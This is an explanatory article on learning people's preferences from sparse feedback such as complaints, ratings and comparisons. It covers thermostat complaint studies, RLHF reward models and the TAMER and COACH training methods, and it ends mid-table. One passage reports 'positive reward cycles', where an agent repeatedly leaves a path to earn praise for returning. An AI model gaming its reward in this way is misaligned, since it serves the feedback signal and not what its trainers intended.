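# Learning what different people want from complaints and satisfaction ratings

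## The learning problem and the forms of feedback

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system works out what people want from how they react to what it does. The system picks an outcome, such as a film to recommend or an answer to a question, and one or more people react. It uses many such reactions to estimate how much each person values each possible outcome, and uses the estimates to make better choices later. An outcome's utility is the value a person places on it, and a policy is the system's rule for choosing outcomes.

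The reactions often carry little information. A binary rating marks one outcome as acceptable or not, with no explanation. For example, a canteen might serve one soup a day and have a green and a red button at the exit. A diner may press red because the soup was too salty or too cold, or just because they had a bad morning. The press looks the same in every case, so the cook has to infer the reason from the pattern over many days and many diners.

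The cook also learns only about the soup that was served. Serving lentil soup on Monday shows how the diners react to lentil soup, but not how they would have reacted to tomato. This is called bandit feedback, because a gambler at a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", finds out what a machine pays only by pulling its lever. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard formal version. It has a set of states (such as a cold Tuesday), a set of actions (the soups) and an unknown reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The best policy is the one with the highest expected reward. A cook who learns on the job must keep choosing between the soup that has done best so far and an untried one that might go badly. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always serving the best soup.

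### What people can give, and what it costs them

The least informative format is complaint-only feedback, such as a "report a problem" link, which records only dissatisfaction. Satisfied people don't have to do anything, but someone who doesn't complain may be satisfied, indifferent or not using the system at all.

A "like" button with no "dislike" beside it is the opposite of a complaint link because it records only approval. In *Rating*, Sparling and Sen (2011) collected 12,847 ratings of films and product reviews from 348 people on four scales: a like button, thumbs up or down, five stars and a 100-point slider. Participants marked 39.4% of the items with only the like button and 73.9% with thumbs. Most of the difference presumably comes from items they did not like and had no way to mark.

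A thumbs-down button therefore adds information, because it distinguishes "no" from no answer, and it takes little extra effort to use. Per film, participants took 3.12 seconds with the like button, 3.91 with thumbs, 4.09 with stars and 5.13 with the slider, and the difference between thumbs and stars was not statistically significant. Product reviews, which participants had to read first, took between 13.59 and 17.06 seconds across the scales. Most of the effort went into forming an opinion rather than clicking. Getting people to click at all is harder. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 1–3% for the share of users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a chatbot's answers, and earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for feedback make users less satisfied.

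A multi-point satisfaction score also records strength of feeling, but people use scales differently. Ji and colleagues describe a common model in which a rating equals the true reward plus a personal bias plus a random error that makes the same person's rating of the same thing vary from day to day. If the bias is large enough to reverse the order of two outcomes, no number of ratings will identify the better one. People may also ignore most of the scale. Sparling and Sen report that YouTube replaced its five stars with thumbs because ratings of two, three and four stars made up only 5% of the total.

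A pairwise comparison states which of two outcomes is better. It is hard to rank by information content, because the person has to take in two outcomes but gives back only one bit. A single score between 0 and 100, as Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) point out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, can take about a hundred values. But a comparison needs no scale, so nobody has to decide what a 7 means. Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, and had some workers enter numbers and others compare pairs. The workers who compared finished sooner in all seven. Judging people's ages from photographs took a median of 31 seconds by comparing and 70 by scoring, and judging the relevance of image-search results took 105 and 185. Part of the gap arises because one comparison covers two items that would otherwise need a score each.

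The time a comparison takes depends mostly on what people are comparing:

- Two video clips of one or two seconds each took 3 to 5 seconds in the experiments of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.
- Two short summaries of a Reddit post took 61.5 seconds on average, according to Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*.
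- Long answers to a question took about 6 minutes per question, according to Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*.

The richest format is a written comment that gives reasons. Annotators in the summary study needed 182.5 seconds to write one, three times as long as a comparison took. Of the comments, 77% were about whether the summary covered the important points and 16% were about accuracy, two kinds of problem that a thumbs-down would have merged. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, used only 100 comments to bring the language model GPT-3 to roughly human-level summarisation.

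How much a comment adds depends on what one wants to predict. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, found that once one annotator's choice between two answers is known, scores and comments help only modestly to predict which answer most annotators preferred. This test favours comparisons, because the majority preference is itself a tally of comparisons. The survey also found that comments predict how strongly an annotator preferred one answer, which a choice alone does not show.

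### The threshold model and the Bradley–Terry model

To get from answers to utilities, a system needs an assumption about how people produce answers. A simple one gives each person i a utility u_i(x) for outcome x and an acceptance threshold τ_i, the utility above which that person is more likely than not to call an outcome acceptable:

P(i accepts x) = σ(u_i(x) − τ_i), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

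Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An outcome at the threshold gets a yes half the time. The chance of a yes is 73% one unit above the threshold, 88% two units above and 12% two units below. The randomness represents mood, inattention and everything else that makes people inconsistent.

For comparisons the standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

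P(i prefers x to y) = σ(u_i(x) − u_i(y))

Comparisons don't depend on the threshold τ_i, because it cancels when we subtract one outcome from the other: (u_i(x) − τ_i) − (u_i(y) − τ_i) = u_i(x) − u_i(y). A strict diner and a lenient one with the same tastes will therefore give the same comparisons. Adding 10 to every utility changes nothing for the same reason. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would in principle recover it, so here only the differences between utilities are identifiable. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) deals with this in the usual way, by requiring the scores to sum to zero.

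The loss matters in practice because comparisons alone can't distinguish a menu of soups that a diner would nearly always send back from one that the diner would nearly always accept. Suppose a diner would accept the leek soup 1% of the time and the turnip soup 0.1% of the time. Under the threshold model, the leek soup lies 4.6 units below the diner's threshold and the turnip soup 6.9 units below, so the Bradley–Terry model gives a 91% chance that the diner prefers the leek. For two soups that the diner would accept 99.9% and 99% of the time, the gap is the same, so the model again gives a 91% chance that the diner prefers the first.

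Binary ratings do separate the two menus. With enough of them, the system can also recover the differences that comparisons measure. The log-odds of acceptance, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal u_i(x) − τ_i, so subtracting one soup's log-odds from another's removes the threshold τ_i. But the system needs many answers about each soup to estimate p, especially when p is close to 0 or 1.

Binary ratings determine only the difference between utility and threshold, so a diner who enjoys little and a diner who demands a lot can look identical. This is harmless when the system deals with one person, but harmful when it combines ratings from people with different thresholds. Suppose Anna (threshold −2) and Ben (threshold +2) both assign tomato soup a utility of 0 and lentil soup a utility of 1. If only Anna rates the tomato and only Ben rates the lentil, the tomato gets 88% approval and the lentil gets 27%,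 even though both of them prefer the lentil.

A complaint-only record mixes dissatisfaction with willingness to complain. If 5% of diners complain, perhaps 5% were unhappy and all of them complained, or perhaps half were unhappy and one in ten of those complained. A five-point score has four thresholds per person instead of one, and it can show how far an outcome is from acceptable if the person uses the scale consistently. A comment can identify which feature of the outcome caused the reaction, but a person or model has to interpret the words. Comparisons can rank two outcomes against each other only if a chain of comparisons connects them. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code but never a poem with code, which leaves no basis for ranking a poem against a program.

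### How much one answer can carry

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the result of a fair coin toss. It carries much less when one of the answers is rare, because the common answer is nearly certain in advance. Information theory puts the content of an answer with probability p at −log₂ p bits. The average over yes and no is the entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

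| Acceptance rate | Bits in a "yes" | Bits in a "no" | Average per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

If 10% of answers are yes, the average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits per answer. At 0.1%, each yes is very informative but so rare that the average falls to about 0.011 bits. About 88 answers at that rate carry as much information as one answer at even odds. The formula is symmetrical, so the same figures hold when only one user in a thousand objects to a service.

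Comparisons can help at these extremes. A rating of the leek soup carries at most 0.08 bits, and a rating of the turnip soup at most 0.011. A direct comparison of the two, with odds of 91 to 9, carries up to 0.44 bits.

All these figures are ceilings, since part of every answer is noise. *How Many Bits Per Rating* (Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) estimated how much information is left after noise by checking how well people's ratings predicted their own later ratings of the same films. A rating carried at least 0.423 bits about the person's preferences on a two-point scale, 0.825 on a six-point scale and 0.813 on a ten-point scale, so finer scales soon stopped helping. Using rating times from Sparling and Sen's study, the paper estimated that a two-point scale yields 0.108 bits per second and a ten-point scale 0.188. This suggests that thumbs up or down is a less efficient way to collect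 preferences, at least for films and for people who have already agreed to rate. However, the per-second estimate combines data from two separate studies and leaves out people who would have been put off by a longer form.

### Reward models

A system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of hours of practice, too much for people to give feedback on all of it. Christiano and colleagues instead used human feedback to train a reward model, which scores outcomes, and trained the system on those scores. The system acted in a simulated environment, and people compared short clips of its behaviour. The researchers adjusted the reward model, a neural network, until the Bradley–Terry formula applied to its scores matched people's choices as closely as possible. The system then practised using these scores and produced new clips for people to compare. People gave feedback on less than 1%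 of the system's interactions with its environment. In the simulated robotics tasks, feedback was limited to 700 comparisons.

The researchers chose comparisons because they found them easier for people to give than numerical scores in some domains, and equally useful. The same argument applies to text, which has no objective scale for the quality of a chatbot's reply. Developers later used the method for summarisation and then for InstructGPT and ChatGPT. An annotator picks the better of two answers, and training pushes the score r of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one by reducing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the standard way to build a reward model. Developers increasingly let other models or fixed rules supply the feedback, but the 2026 survey found that most large-scale pipelines rely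 mainly on comparisons, which it calls "binary preferences". Reward models can also learn from yes-or-no ratings, and Ji and colleagues argue that the advantage of comparisons depends on people giving them with less bias and noise than ratings.

### Many people, few answers

So far the system has mostly had to please one person. In the canteen example, the cook serves a chilli soup to 100 diners. Half of them love spice and accept the soup 90% of the time, while the other half accept it 10% of the time. These are two user types, groups of people assumed to share the same preferences, and the cook doesn't know who belongs to which. Pooling means fitting one model to everybody's answers as if one person had given them. The pooled acceptance rate is 50%, the same as for a dull soup that every diner accepts half the time. The cook therefore can't distinguish the soups by their pooled rates, even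 though the chilli soup should stay on the menu for some people and the dull soup perhaps for nobody.

Whether the cook can find this out depends on the query budget, the number of reactions available, counted both in total and per person. If each diner gives one anonymous answer, the two soups produce the same data however many diners there are. If each diner answers twice, the two answers match 82% of the time for the chilli soup (0.9² + 0.1²) and 50% of the time for the dull one. The cook can therefore detect the two types from 50 diners who answer twice but not from 100 who answer once, although both groups give 100 answers.

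Comparisons have the same problem. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Pukdee and colleagues that nobody can recover the population's average utility if each user gives only one comparison. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also shows that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. Yet *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that the datasets developers use to train language models pool answers from anonymous annotators. The usual Bradley–Terry fit assumes that it makes no difference who answered.

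For chatbots, the types might differ simply in the answer length they prefer. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates 60 raters in three equal groups. One group prefers answers of 20 to 35 words, another prefers 60 to 90, and the third prefers technical or formal answers of 40 to 60. No length falls within all three ranges, so a single policy that ignores who is asking can't satisfy every group. One way to address this is to offer more than one option at a time. In *Bandit Approaches to Preference Learning Problems with Multiple Populations*, Bhargava, Ganti and Nowak (2016) study learners that may make two choices in each round, because there might be no single choice that is good for the whole population.

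## Office temperature: several occupants and one thermostat

An office thermostat is one of the simplest cases of learning preferences from complaints. The outcome is a single temperature shared by everyone in the room. Most people say nothing until they are uncomfortable, so the only feedback is complaints, but people who complain nearly always say whether they are too hot or too cold.

### What complaint records show

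In *Statistical Analysis of Unsolicited Thermal Sensation Complaints in Commercial Buildings* (1998), Clifford Federspiel, an engineer at the building equipment maker Johnson Controls, analysed maintenance logs covering 23,500 people in 690 buildings. Federspiel could find no earlier study of unsolicited complaints. Temperature was the most common complaint, ahead of burnt-out bulbs, blocked toilets and leaks.

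The most detailed temperature data came from a site near the Gulf coast of Texas where about 7,500 people worked. Over twelve months they phoned in 1,373 complaints that it was too hot and 950 that it was too cold, usually reading the temperature off the thermostat. The average reading was 79.9°F (26.6°C) for the hot complaints and 65.7°F (18.7°C) for the cold ones, and the two sets of readings hardly overlapped. Federspiel calculated that about 96.5% of the complaints would not have occurred if the buildings had stayed between 70 and 75°F (21 to 24°C). He concluded that most complaints came from faulty or poorly controlled equipment and few from differences in what people preferred.

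The log supports the point about equipment better than the point about taste. It lists the temperatures at which people complained, but not the hours they spent at each temperature without complaining. If buildings stayed between 70 and 75°F all year, people would have more hours to disagree about 71 and 74. People also put up with a lot before they phone. The Texas figures work out at one complaint per person every three years, so someone who would like the room two degrees warmer probably puts on a jumper instead of phoning. *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints* (Awalgaonkar, Bilionis and colleagues, 2019) cites field data suggesting that preferred temperatures may differ by as much as 3°C between people.

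Each person complains so rarely that a log can describe a building's occupants as a group but hardly any of them individually. Federspiel fitted one bell curve to a group's heat complaints and another to its cold complaints, and used the temperature where the two cross to estimate the group's "neutral" temperature. In summer the estimate was 75.6°F for men and 75.8°F for women. In winter it was 2.0°F lower for men and 0.7°F lower for women.

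He then built a model that predicts how often people will complain, in *Predicting the Frequency and Cost of Hot and Cold Complaints in Buildings* (2000). It uses level-crossing theory, a branch of statistics that counts how often a fluctuating quantity passes a given level. The room temperature drifts up and down, and a complaint occurs when it crosses the level that somebody will no longer tolerate. For fluctuations that follow a bell curve, the theory's standard formula is:

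complaints per year = f × exp(−m² / (2s²))

Here m is the average margin between the room temperature and the complaint level, s is the standard deviation of that margin, and f is how many times a year the margin falls below its average. Suppose the margin averages 6°F and s is 2°F. Warming the building by one degree cuts the average margin to 5°F and roughly quadruples the heat complaints. If the average margin stays at 6°F but s grows to 2.5°F, with f unchanged, complaints increase fivefold. Poor control can therefore produce many more complaints even when the average temperature stays the same. Federspiel added labour costs to the model so that a manager could weigh the energy saved by a less comfortable temperature against the cost of the extra service calls.

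In *Recalibration of the complaint prediction model*, Federspiel, Martin and Yan tested the model on new data from six buildings in three regions and found that it predicted too few heat complaints. After they refitted it, the correlation between predicted and actual complaints was 0.49, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. When the average temperature rose by 3°F, heat complaints went up 2.4 times instead of the predicted 5.3. They attributed the gap to under-reporting, which the chief engineer had noticed. They could not have detected this from the complaint log alone, because an occupant who is too hot but doesn't complain looks the same in the log as a satisfied one.

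### Sixty-four settings and one person

Knowing whether a person is too hot or too cold makes the search for a better setting much shorter. Suppose a thermostat has 64 settings, numbered from coldest to warmest, and Dana accepts a band of four adjacent ones. She complains whenever the setting is outside this band, and only then. The system is given the width of the band but not its position.

If Dana's complaint is just "no", the best plan is to try settings 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64. Any four adjacent settings include exactly one multiple of four, so one of these 16 trials must succeed. No plan can guarantee success in 15. Dana's band can start at any setting from 1 to 61, so there are 61 possible bands, and each setting belongs to at most four of them. Fifteen trials therefore cover at most 60 bands, leaving at least one that could be Dana's.

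If Dana says "too hot" or "too cold", each complaint also rules out every setting on one side of the one tried. The system can start at 32, go to 16 or 48 depending on her answer, and keep halving what remains. The longest search takes five trials (32, 48, 56, 60, 64). Four trials are not always enough, because a four-trial plan can include at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different settings, which again cover at most 60 of the 61 bands.

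The first bare "no" rules out 4 of the 61 bands and carries 0.1 bits of information. The first "too hot" rules out more than half the bands and carries 1.1 bits. The difference matters in an office because each trial is slow. The room that Awalgaonkar and colleagues used took about half an hour to reach a new temperature. At that rate, 16 trials take an eight-hour working day, and five take two and a half hours.

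Real people are less consistent than Dana. Federspiel cites evidence that one person's ratings of the same conditions on different occasions vary about as much as different people's ratings do. If one answer in ten is wrong, all five are right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and a single wrong answer can send the search into the wrong half. A practical system therefore has to ask some questions more than once.

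### Three people in the same room

Now Erik and Fay move into Dana's office. Dana accepts settings 35 to 38, Erik 37 to 40 and Fay 38 to 41, so only setting 38 suits all three. Every trial now produces three reactions:

| Setting tried | Dana | Erik | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | too cold | too cold | too cold |
| 48 | too hot | too hot | too hot |
| 40 | too hot | silent | silent |
| 36 | silent | too cold | too cold |
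| 38 | silent | silent | silent |

The search takes five trials, and no such search needs more than six, however many people share the room. There may now be only one setting that suits everyone, instead of a band of four. That setting can be any of the 58 from 4 to 61, because no band ends before 4 or starts after 61, and six rounds of halving are enough for up to 63 settings.

With bare complaints, having more people makes the search much longer. If the system learns only that somebody objected, it may have to try all 58 settings. If it knows who objected, it needs at most 18 trials: up to 16 to find a multiple of four that each person accepts, and two more to check settings between neighbouring multiples.

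Suppose instead that Dana accepts only settings 27 to 30. At setting 32 she says "too hot" while Erik and Fay say "too cold", so a single trial shows that no setting suits everyone. If all three had complained without saying whether they were too hot or too cold, the trial would not have shown this, and the system would have kept searching for a setting that suits everyone.

More feedback won't remove this conflict, so someone has to decide whose comfort counts. Settings 38 to 40 satisfy Erik and Fay but leave Dana complaining every day. Averaging the midpoints of the three bands (28.5, 38.5 and 39.5) gives 35.5, which satisfies nobody. The occupants could take turns. Alternatively, *Cohort comfort models* (Quintana, Schiavon and colleagues, 2022) suggests setting the temperature in shared offices to suit as many people as possible and giving everybody a desk fan, foot warmer or heated chair.

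### Personal comfort models and active learning

To choose among such options, a system first needs to know what each person wants. Building standards have long relied on the predicted mean vote, a formula by the engineer Ole Fanger that estimates how warm or cold a group of people will feel on average. Quintana and colleagues cite a study in which the formula predicted individuals' sensations correctly only 33% of the time. A personal comfort model instead predicts one person's answers from that person's earlier answers. But it needs many answers, and previous studies put the number at 50, 60, 90 or 200 per person.

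Active learning reduces the number of questions needed by choosing which conditions to ask about. Someone who finds 20°C too cold and 26°C too hot will almost certainly object to 18°C and 28°C, so a question about 23°C is more informative than one about either extreme.

Awalgaonkar and colleagues treat each answer as a clue to the slope of a person's utility curve. "Prefer warmer" means utility is rising at the current temperature, "prefer cooler" means it is falling, and "satisfied" means it is level. They assume the curve has one peak and estimate its location with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assigns probabilities to possible curves. The system then asks about the temperature with the highest expected improvement over the best one so far. In tests with six people and three simulated occupants, the system found a preferred temperature after 5 to 11 answers. An earlier study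 needed about 90, but it estimated a person's comfort over the whole range of temperatures, not just the peak.

The group had considered pairwise comparisons but dropped them after pilot studies, because the two temperatures were half an hour apart and people were likely to have forgotten how the first one felt.

*Enhancing personalised thermal comfort models with Active Learning for improved HVAC controls* (Tekler, Lei and colleagues, 2023) applies active learning to a shared room. The researchers first collected answers from 58 people in a 50-square-metre test room in Singapore. Groups of five or six spent a working day there while the researchers changed the air temperature (24 to 28°C) and air speed every half hour, in random order. Participants answered "cooler", "no change" or "warmer" three times per half hour, which gave 1,563 usable answers.

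The researchers then simulated the room and its cooling system. At each step, the simulation drew answers that six people had given under similar conditions. Several models, each trained on a different part of the data, predicted these answers, and the system asked for the real ones only where the models disagreed most. It used the real answers to update each person's comfort range, then set the room to the highest temperature that suited the largest number of people.

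Active learning matched a model trained on all the answers while using 69% of them. With or without it, the controller reached the same setting of 27.9°C after about 37 days. Until then, the share of occupants likely to be comfortable averaged 98.3% with active learning and 99.5% without. Compared with a fixed 27°C and a fan, the controller saved 4.6% of energy with active learning and 3.5% without, but only because it happened to choose warmer settings in the early weeks when using active learning. The comfort figures come from a simulation built on one day of answers per person, so they don't show how satisfied people would be after a month at 27.9°C.

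### Borrowing answers from similar people

A new occupant has given no answers for the system to learn from. Quintana and colleagues deal with this by sorting people into cohorts, user types that the system works out from data. They used records from 20 people in Singapore, with at least 231 usable answers each, and from 35 people in California, with 60 answers each. They trained a personal model for each participant and tested it on everyone else's answers. If Dana's model predicts Erik's answers well, the two probably react to temperature in similar ways and belong in the same cohort. A newcomer joins the cohort whose model best predicts their first answers.

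One answer was enough to choose a person's cohort, which is less surprising given that there were only two or three cohorts. Predictions were then about 10% better on average than those of a single model built from everyone's data. They improved for roughly half of the people in Singapore and a third of those in California, and changed little for the rest.

Joining the wrong cohort lowered accuracy much more. When the researchers deliberately put people in the worst-fitting cohort, the median share of correct predictions fell from 63% to 32% in the Singapore data and from 72% to 15% in the California data. Sorting people by sex didn't help, since predictions were about as good when the researchers put people in the group for the opposite sex. Sorting them by their answers to a questionnaire about satisfaction with life raised accuracy from 52% to about 55%, but that test covered only ten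 people.

### Controllers that learn as they go

Wang, Shi and Jones (2025), in *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, describe a controller that learns from an occupant who says at the end of each day whether it was better than the day before. They call these answers binary preference feedback, though each is a pairwise comparison rather than a binary rating, and model them with the Bradley–Terry formula. The controller adjusts two settings, the minimum daytime temperature and the heating price above which that minimum drops to 20°C. Each day it considers every utility function that fits the answers reasonably well and picks the settings that could improve most on the day before, given the weather.

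Over two simulated months, it cut heating costs by up to 18.6% for an occupant who cared only about cost and raised utility by up to 23% for one who cared only about comfort. A version that ignored the weather did worse than the standard controller in several of its eight runs for the comfort-minded occupant. Each simulation had only one occupant, represented by a formula that could compare today with yesterday perfectly. It isn't clear that real occupants could do the same, since Awalgaonkar and colleagues expected people to forget a temperature within half an hour.

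Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, used recordings of 14 people's heart rate, skin temperature and surroundings, along with their answers of "cooler", "no change" or "warmer". The researchers trained a model to predict each person's answers, then used it in place of that person to train three kinds of controller. A contextual bandit uses the current measurements to pick the temperature change with the best immediate result. The other two, Q-learning and a deep Q-network, also take later effects into account. The bandit achieved the highest predicted comfort, and Q-learning the most for a given amount of heating or cooling.

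These results are limited by the accuracy of the stand-ins, which ranged from 39% to 89% across participants. For one participant, the model was right 89% of the time but did no better than chance, because that person nearly always gave the same answer. The study measured "comfort" as the stand-in's predicted probability of "no change" and did not involve a real heating or cooling system.

### Strategic complaints

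All of these methods assume that people answer truthfully. But in a shared room, a complaint can change the temperature for everyone, so people who disagree have a reason to exaggerate.

Suppose a thermostat accepts requests between 16 and 30°C and sets the room to their average. Gita's ideal is 20°C, Hugo's is 22°C and Ines's is 24°C. If all three are honest, the room is at 22°C. Ines can do better by asking for 30°C, which raises the average to 24°C and leaves Gita four degrees above her ideal instead of two. Gita responds by asking for 16°C and Hugo by asking for 20°C, and the room is back at 22°C. Nobody can now gain by changing their request, but the preferences the system has recorded, 16, 20 and 30°C, are all false.

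A voting rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others do. Choosing the median, or middle, request has this property. If everyone answers honestly, the median is Hugo's request of 22°C. If Ines asks for 30°C instead of 24°C, the median stays the same. She can change it only by asking for less than 22°C, which would make the room too cold for her. Similarly, Gita can only make the room warmer than she wants, and Hugo already has his ideal temperature. This reasoning requires each person to have one ideal temperature and to like other temperatures less the further they are from it. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin described all the strategy-proof rules for this setting that use only people's stated ideals, and they are all variants of the median.

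The system can find the median without asking anyone to name a temperature. It can ask everyone whether they want the room warmer, cooler or unchanged, and move one step whenever more than half want the same direction. With Gita, Hugo and Ines, it stops at 22°C. It has to count people rather than complaints, or Ines could sway the result by phoning ten times. It also needs answers from people who would normally stay silent. The main drawback is that the median ignores strength of feeling, so Ines gets 22°C whether she finds it slightly cool or is too cold to type.

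Choosing the setting that most people accept is easier to manipulate. In the earlier example, setting 38 suited Dana, Erik and Fay. Suppose Fay prefers warmer rooms and claims to accept only 39 to 41. No setting now appears to suit all three, and every setting from 37 to 40 appears to suit two of them. The rule in Tekler and colleagues' simulation picks the highest of the most widely accepted temperatures, so it would move the room to 40, which is better for Fay but too hot for Dana.

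There is little evidence on how often office workers exaggerate. Federspiel assumed that callers reported temperatures accurately, and had no automatic record to check them against. About 36% of heat complaints came at 79°F or below and 52% at 80°F or below, so roughly one caller in six reported exactly 80°F. He suggests that people were rounding to a familiar number or that 80°F set off complaints for physical or psychological reasons. Exaggeration could also explain the cluster at 80°F, but callers who reported more extreme temperatures did not get faster repairs, so they had little to gain from it. The Singapore answers don't show how often people exaggerate either, because the researchers changed the temperature in random order and participants could not influence it by complaining.

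## Trainers who reward, punish or say nothing

People can also teach a robot or a computer program, called an agent, by watching it take one action after another and pressing only "good" or "bad". Office workers usually say whether they are too hot or too cold, but a trainer with these two buttons can't say what would have been better. Trainers also let many actions pass without pressing anything.

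An agent can count each "good" press as +1 and each "bad" press as −1, and learn by trial and error to collect the highest total. But a robot dog that earns praise for returning to the path can then earn more by repeatedly leaving it and coming back. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which such "positive reward cycles" led to behaviour the trainers hadn't intended. Later methods therefore treat each press as a comment on what the agent has just done.

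### TAMER: predicting the trainer's mark

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A TAMER agent learns to predict the mark its trainer would give each action in each situation, and takes the action with the highest prediction. In the simplest case, each new mark corrects the prediction like this:

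new prediction = old prediction + step size × (mark − old prediction)

The agent considers only the next mark, not the total over time. This works because the trainer has already thought ahead. For example, someone who sees a robot heading for a wall can press "bad" before it crashes. Considering only the next mark also removes the agent's incentive to leave the path, since leaving it earns an immediate "bad".

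People need a moment to react, so in fast tasks TAMER spreads each reward or punishment over the actions taken in the previous fraction of a second. When the trainer gives neither, TAMER doesn't change its predictions, because the trainer may have looked away or may have been satisfied and left.

Knox and Stone had nine people train agents to play the computer game Tetris. After two practice runs, the trainers' agents cleared an average of 66 lines per game by the third game. Most trainers stopped giving marks by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further. The strongest automatic methods in the comparison eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games and had learned nothing in the first hundred.

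Another 19 people trained a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to get up a steep hill. The four with no background in computer science did at least as well as the other 15.

### COACH: marks relative to current behaviour

TAMER works best if a trainer gives the same action the same feedback throughout training. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, but had not tested this.

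MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. In the first two rounds, the dog walked straight through the green squares, took a detour around them or took the best route, depending on the worker's group. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 to +50.

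| Route in the first two rounds | Average mark for the first step of the detour |
|---|---|
| Through the green | +9.8 |
| The same detour | −18.3 |
| The best route | −10.8 |

Workers who had seen the dog do worse tended to reward the step, while the others tended to punish it.

MacGlashan and colleagues built this into a method called COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". It treats a mark as an estimate of an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's current behaviour:

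A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then carrying on as usual, and V(s) is the value of behaving as usual from the start. Suppose three routes are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the dog always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of 5, so the trainer praises the dog for trying it. Once the dog always takes the best route, the middle one has an advantage of −5, and the trainer scolds the dog for taking it. The advantage of the best route shrinks to zero as the dog adopts it, so the trainer can gradually stop rewarding that choice.

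COACH doesn't predict marks. It uses them to adjust the policy directly:

change in policy settings = step size × mark × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. A "good" moves the policy in that direction, a "bad" moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves it unchanged. The 2026 survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* still classes the two methods separately. It describes TAMER as replacing the task's reward with predicted marks and COACH as guiding the policy.

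The dog experiment supports the idea behind COACH better than it supports the formula. Repeating the dog's usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet workers gave the detour an average mark of −18.3. They probably also judged it against the shortest route, which they had been told to teach. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH settles on a stable policy when marks equal the advantage, but real trainers' marks seem to match it only roughly.

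A test with a small wheeled robot shows the difference between the two methods. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train the robot, giving it many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a pink ball and teaching it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They then gave it one more reward for staying, and it drove forward.

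Suppose, for example, that the robot predicts a mark of 6 for staying and 4 for driving forward, and moves its prediction halfway towards each new mark. A single reward of 1 for staying lowers that prediction to 3.5, so driving forward now looks better. With COACH, the same reward makes staying more likely, because any positive mark strengthens the action it follows.

COACH learned all five behaviours in the robot study, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons. However, the trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately used techniques that COACH supports, so the study doesn't show how well an ordinary owner would do.

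Marks that depend on current behaviour don't help every learner, either. *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) simulated teachers training an agent to reach a goal without entering prohibited rooms. When marks depended on the agent's current behaviour, agents that planned far ahead reached the goal but broke the rules, while short-sighted agents kept the rules but rarely reached the goal. When the teacher judged each action against a fixed standard, agents that planned ahead reached the goal and kept the rules. The researchers' explanation was that the agent treated each mark as a judgement of its latest action, while the teacher was judging long-term consequences.

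### What silence means

TAMER and COACH learn nothing from silence. But many dog trainers give a treat for a correct action and nothing for a wrong one, so a dog that gets no treat can infer that it made a mistake. If a trainer only scolds, the dog can infer from silence that it did well.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, describe a trainer's habits with two numbers: how often the trainer stays silent after a correct action, and how often after a wrong one. Take three trainers who never misjudge an action:

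| Trainer | Silent after a correct action | Silent after an error | Silence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas punishes 70% of errors and rewards 10% of correct actions | 90% | 30% | "correct", 3 to 1 |
| Karin rewards 70% of correct actions and punishes 10% of errors | 30% | 90% | "wrong", 3 to 1 |
| Lars rewards 70% of correct actions and punishes 70% of errors | 30% | 30% | neither |

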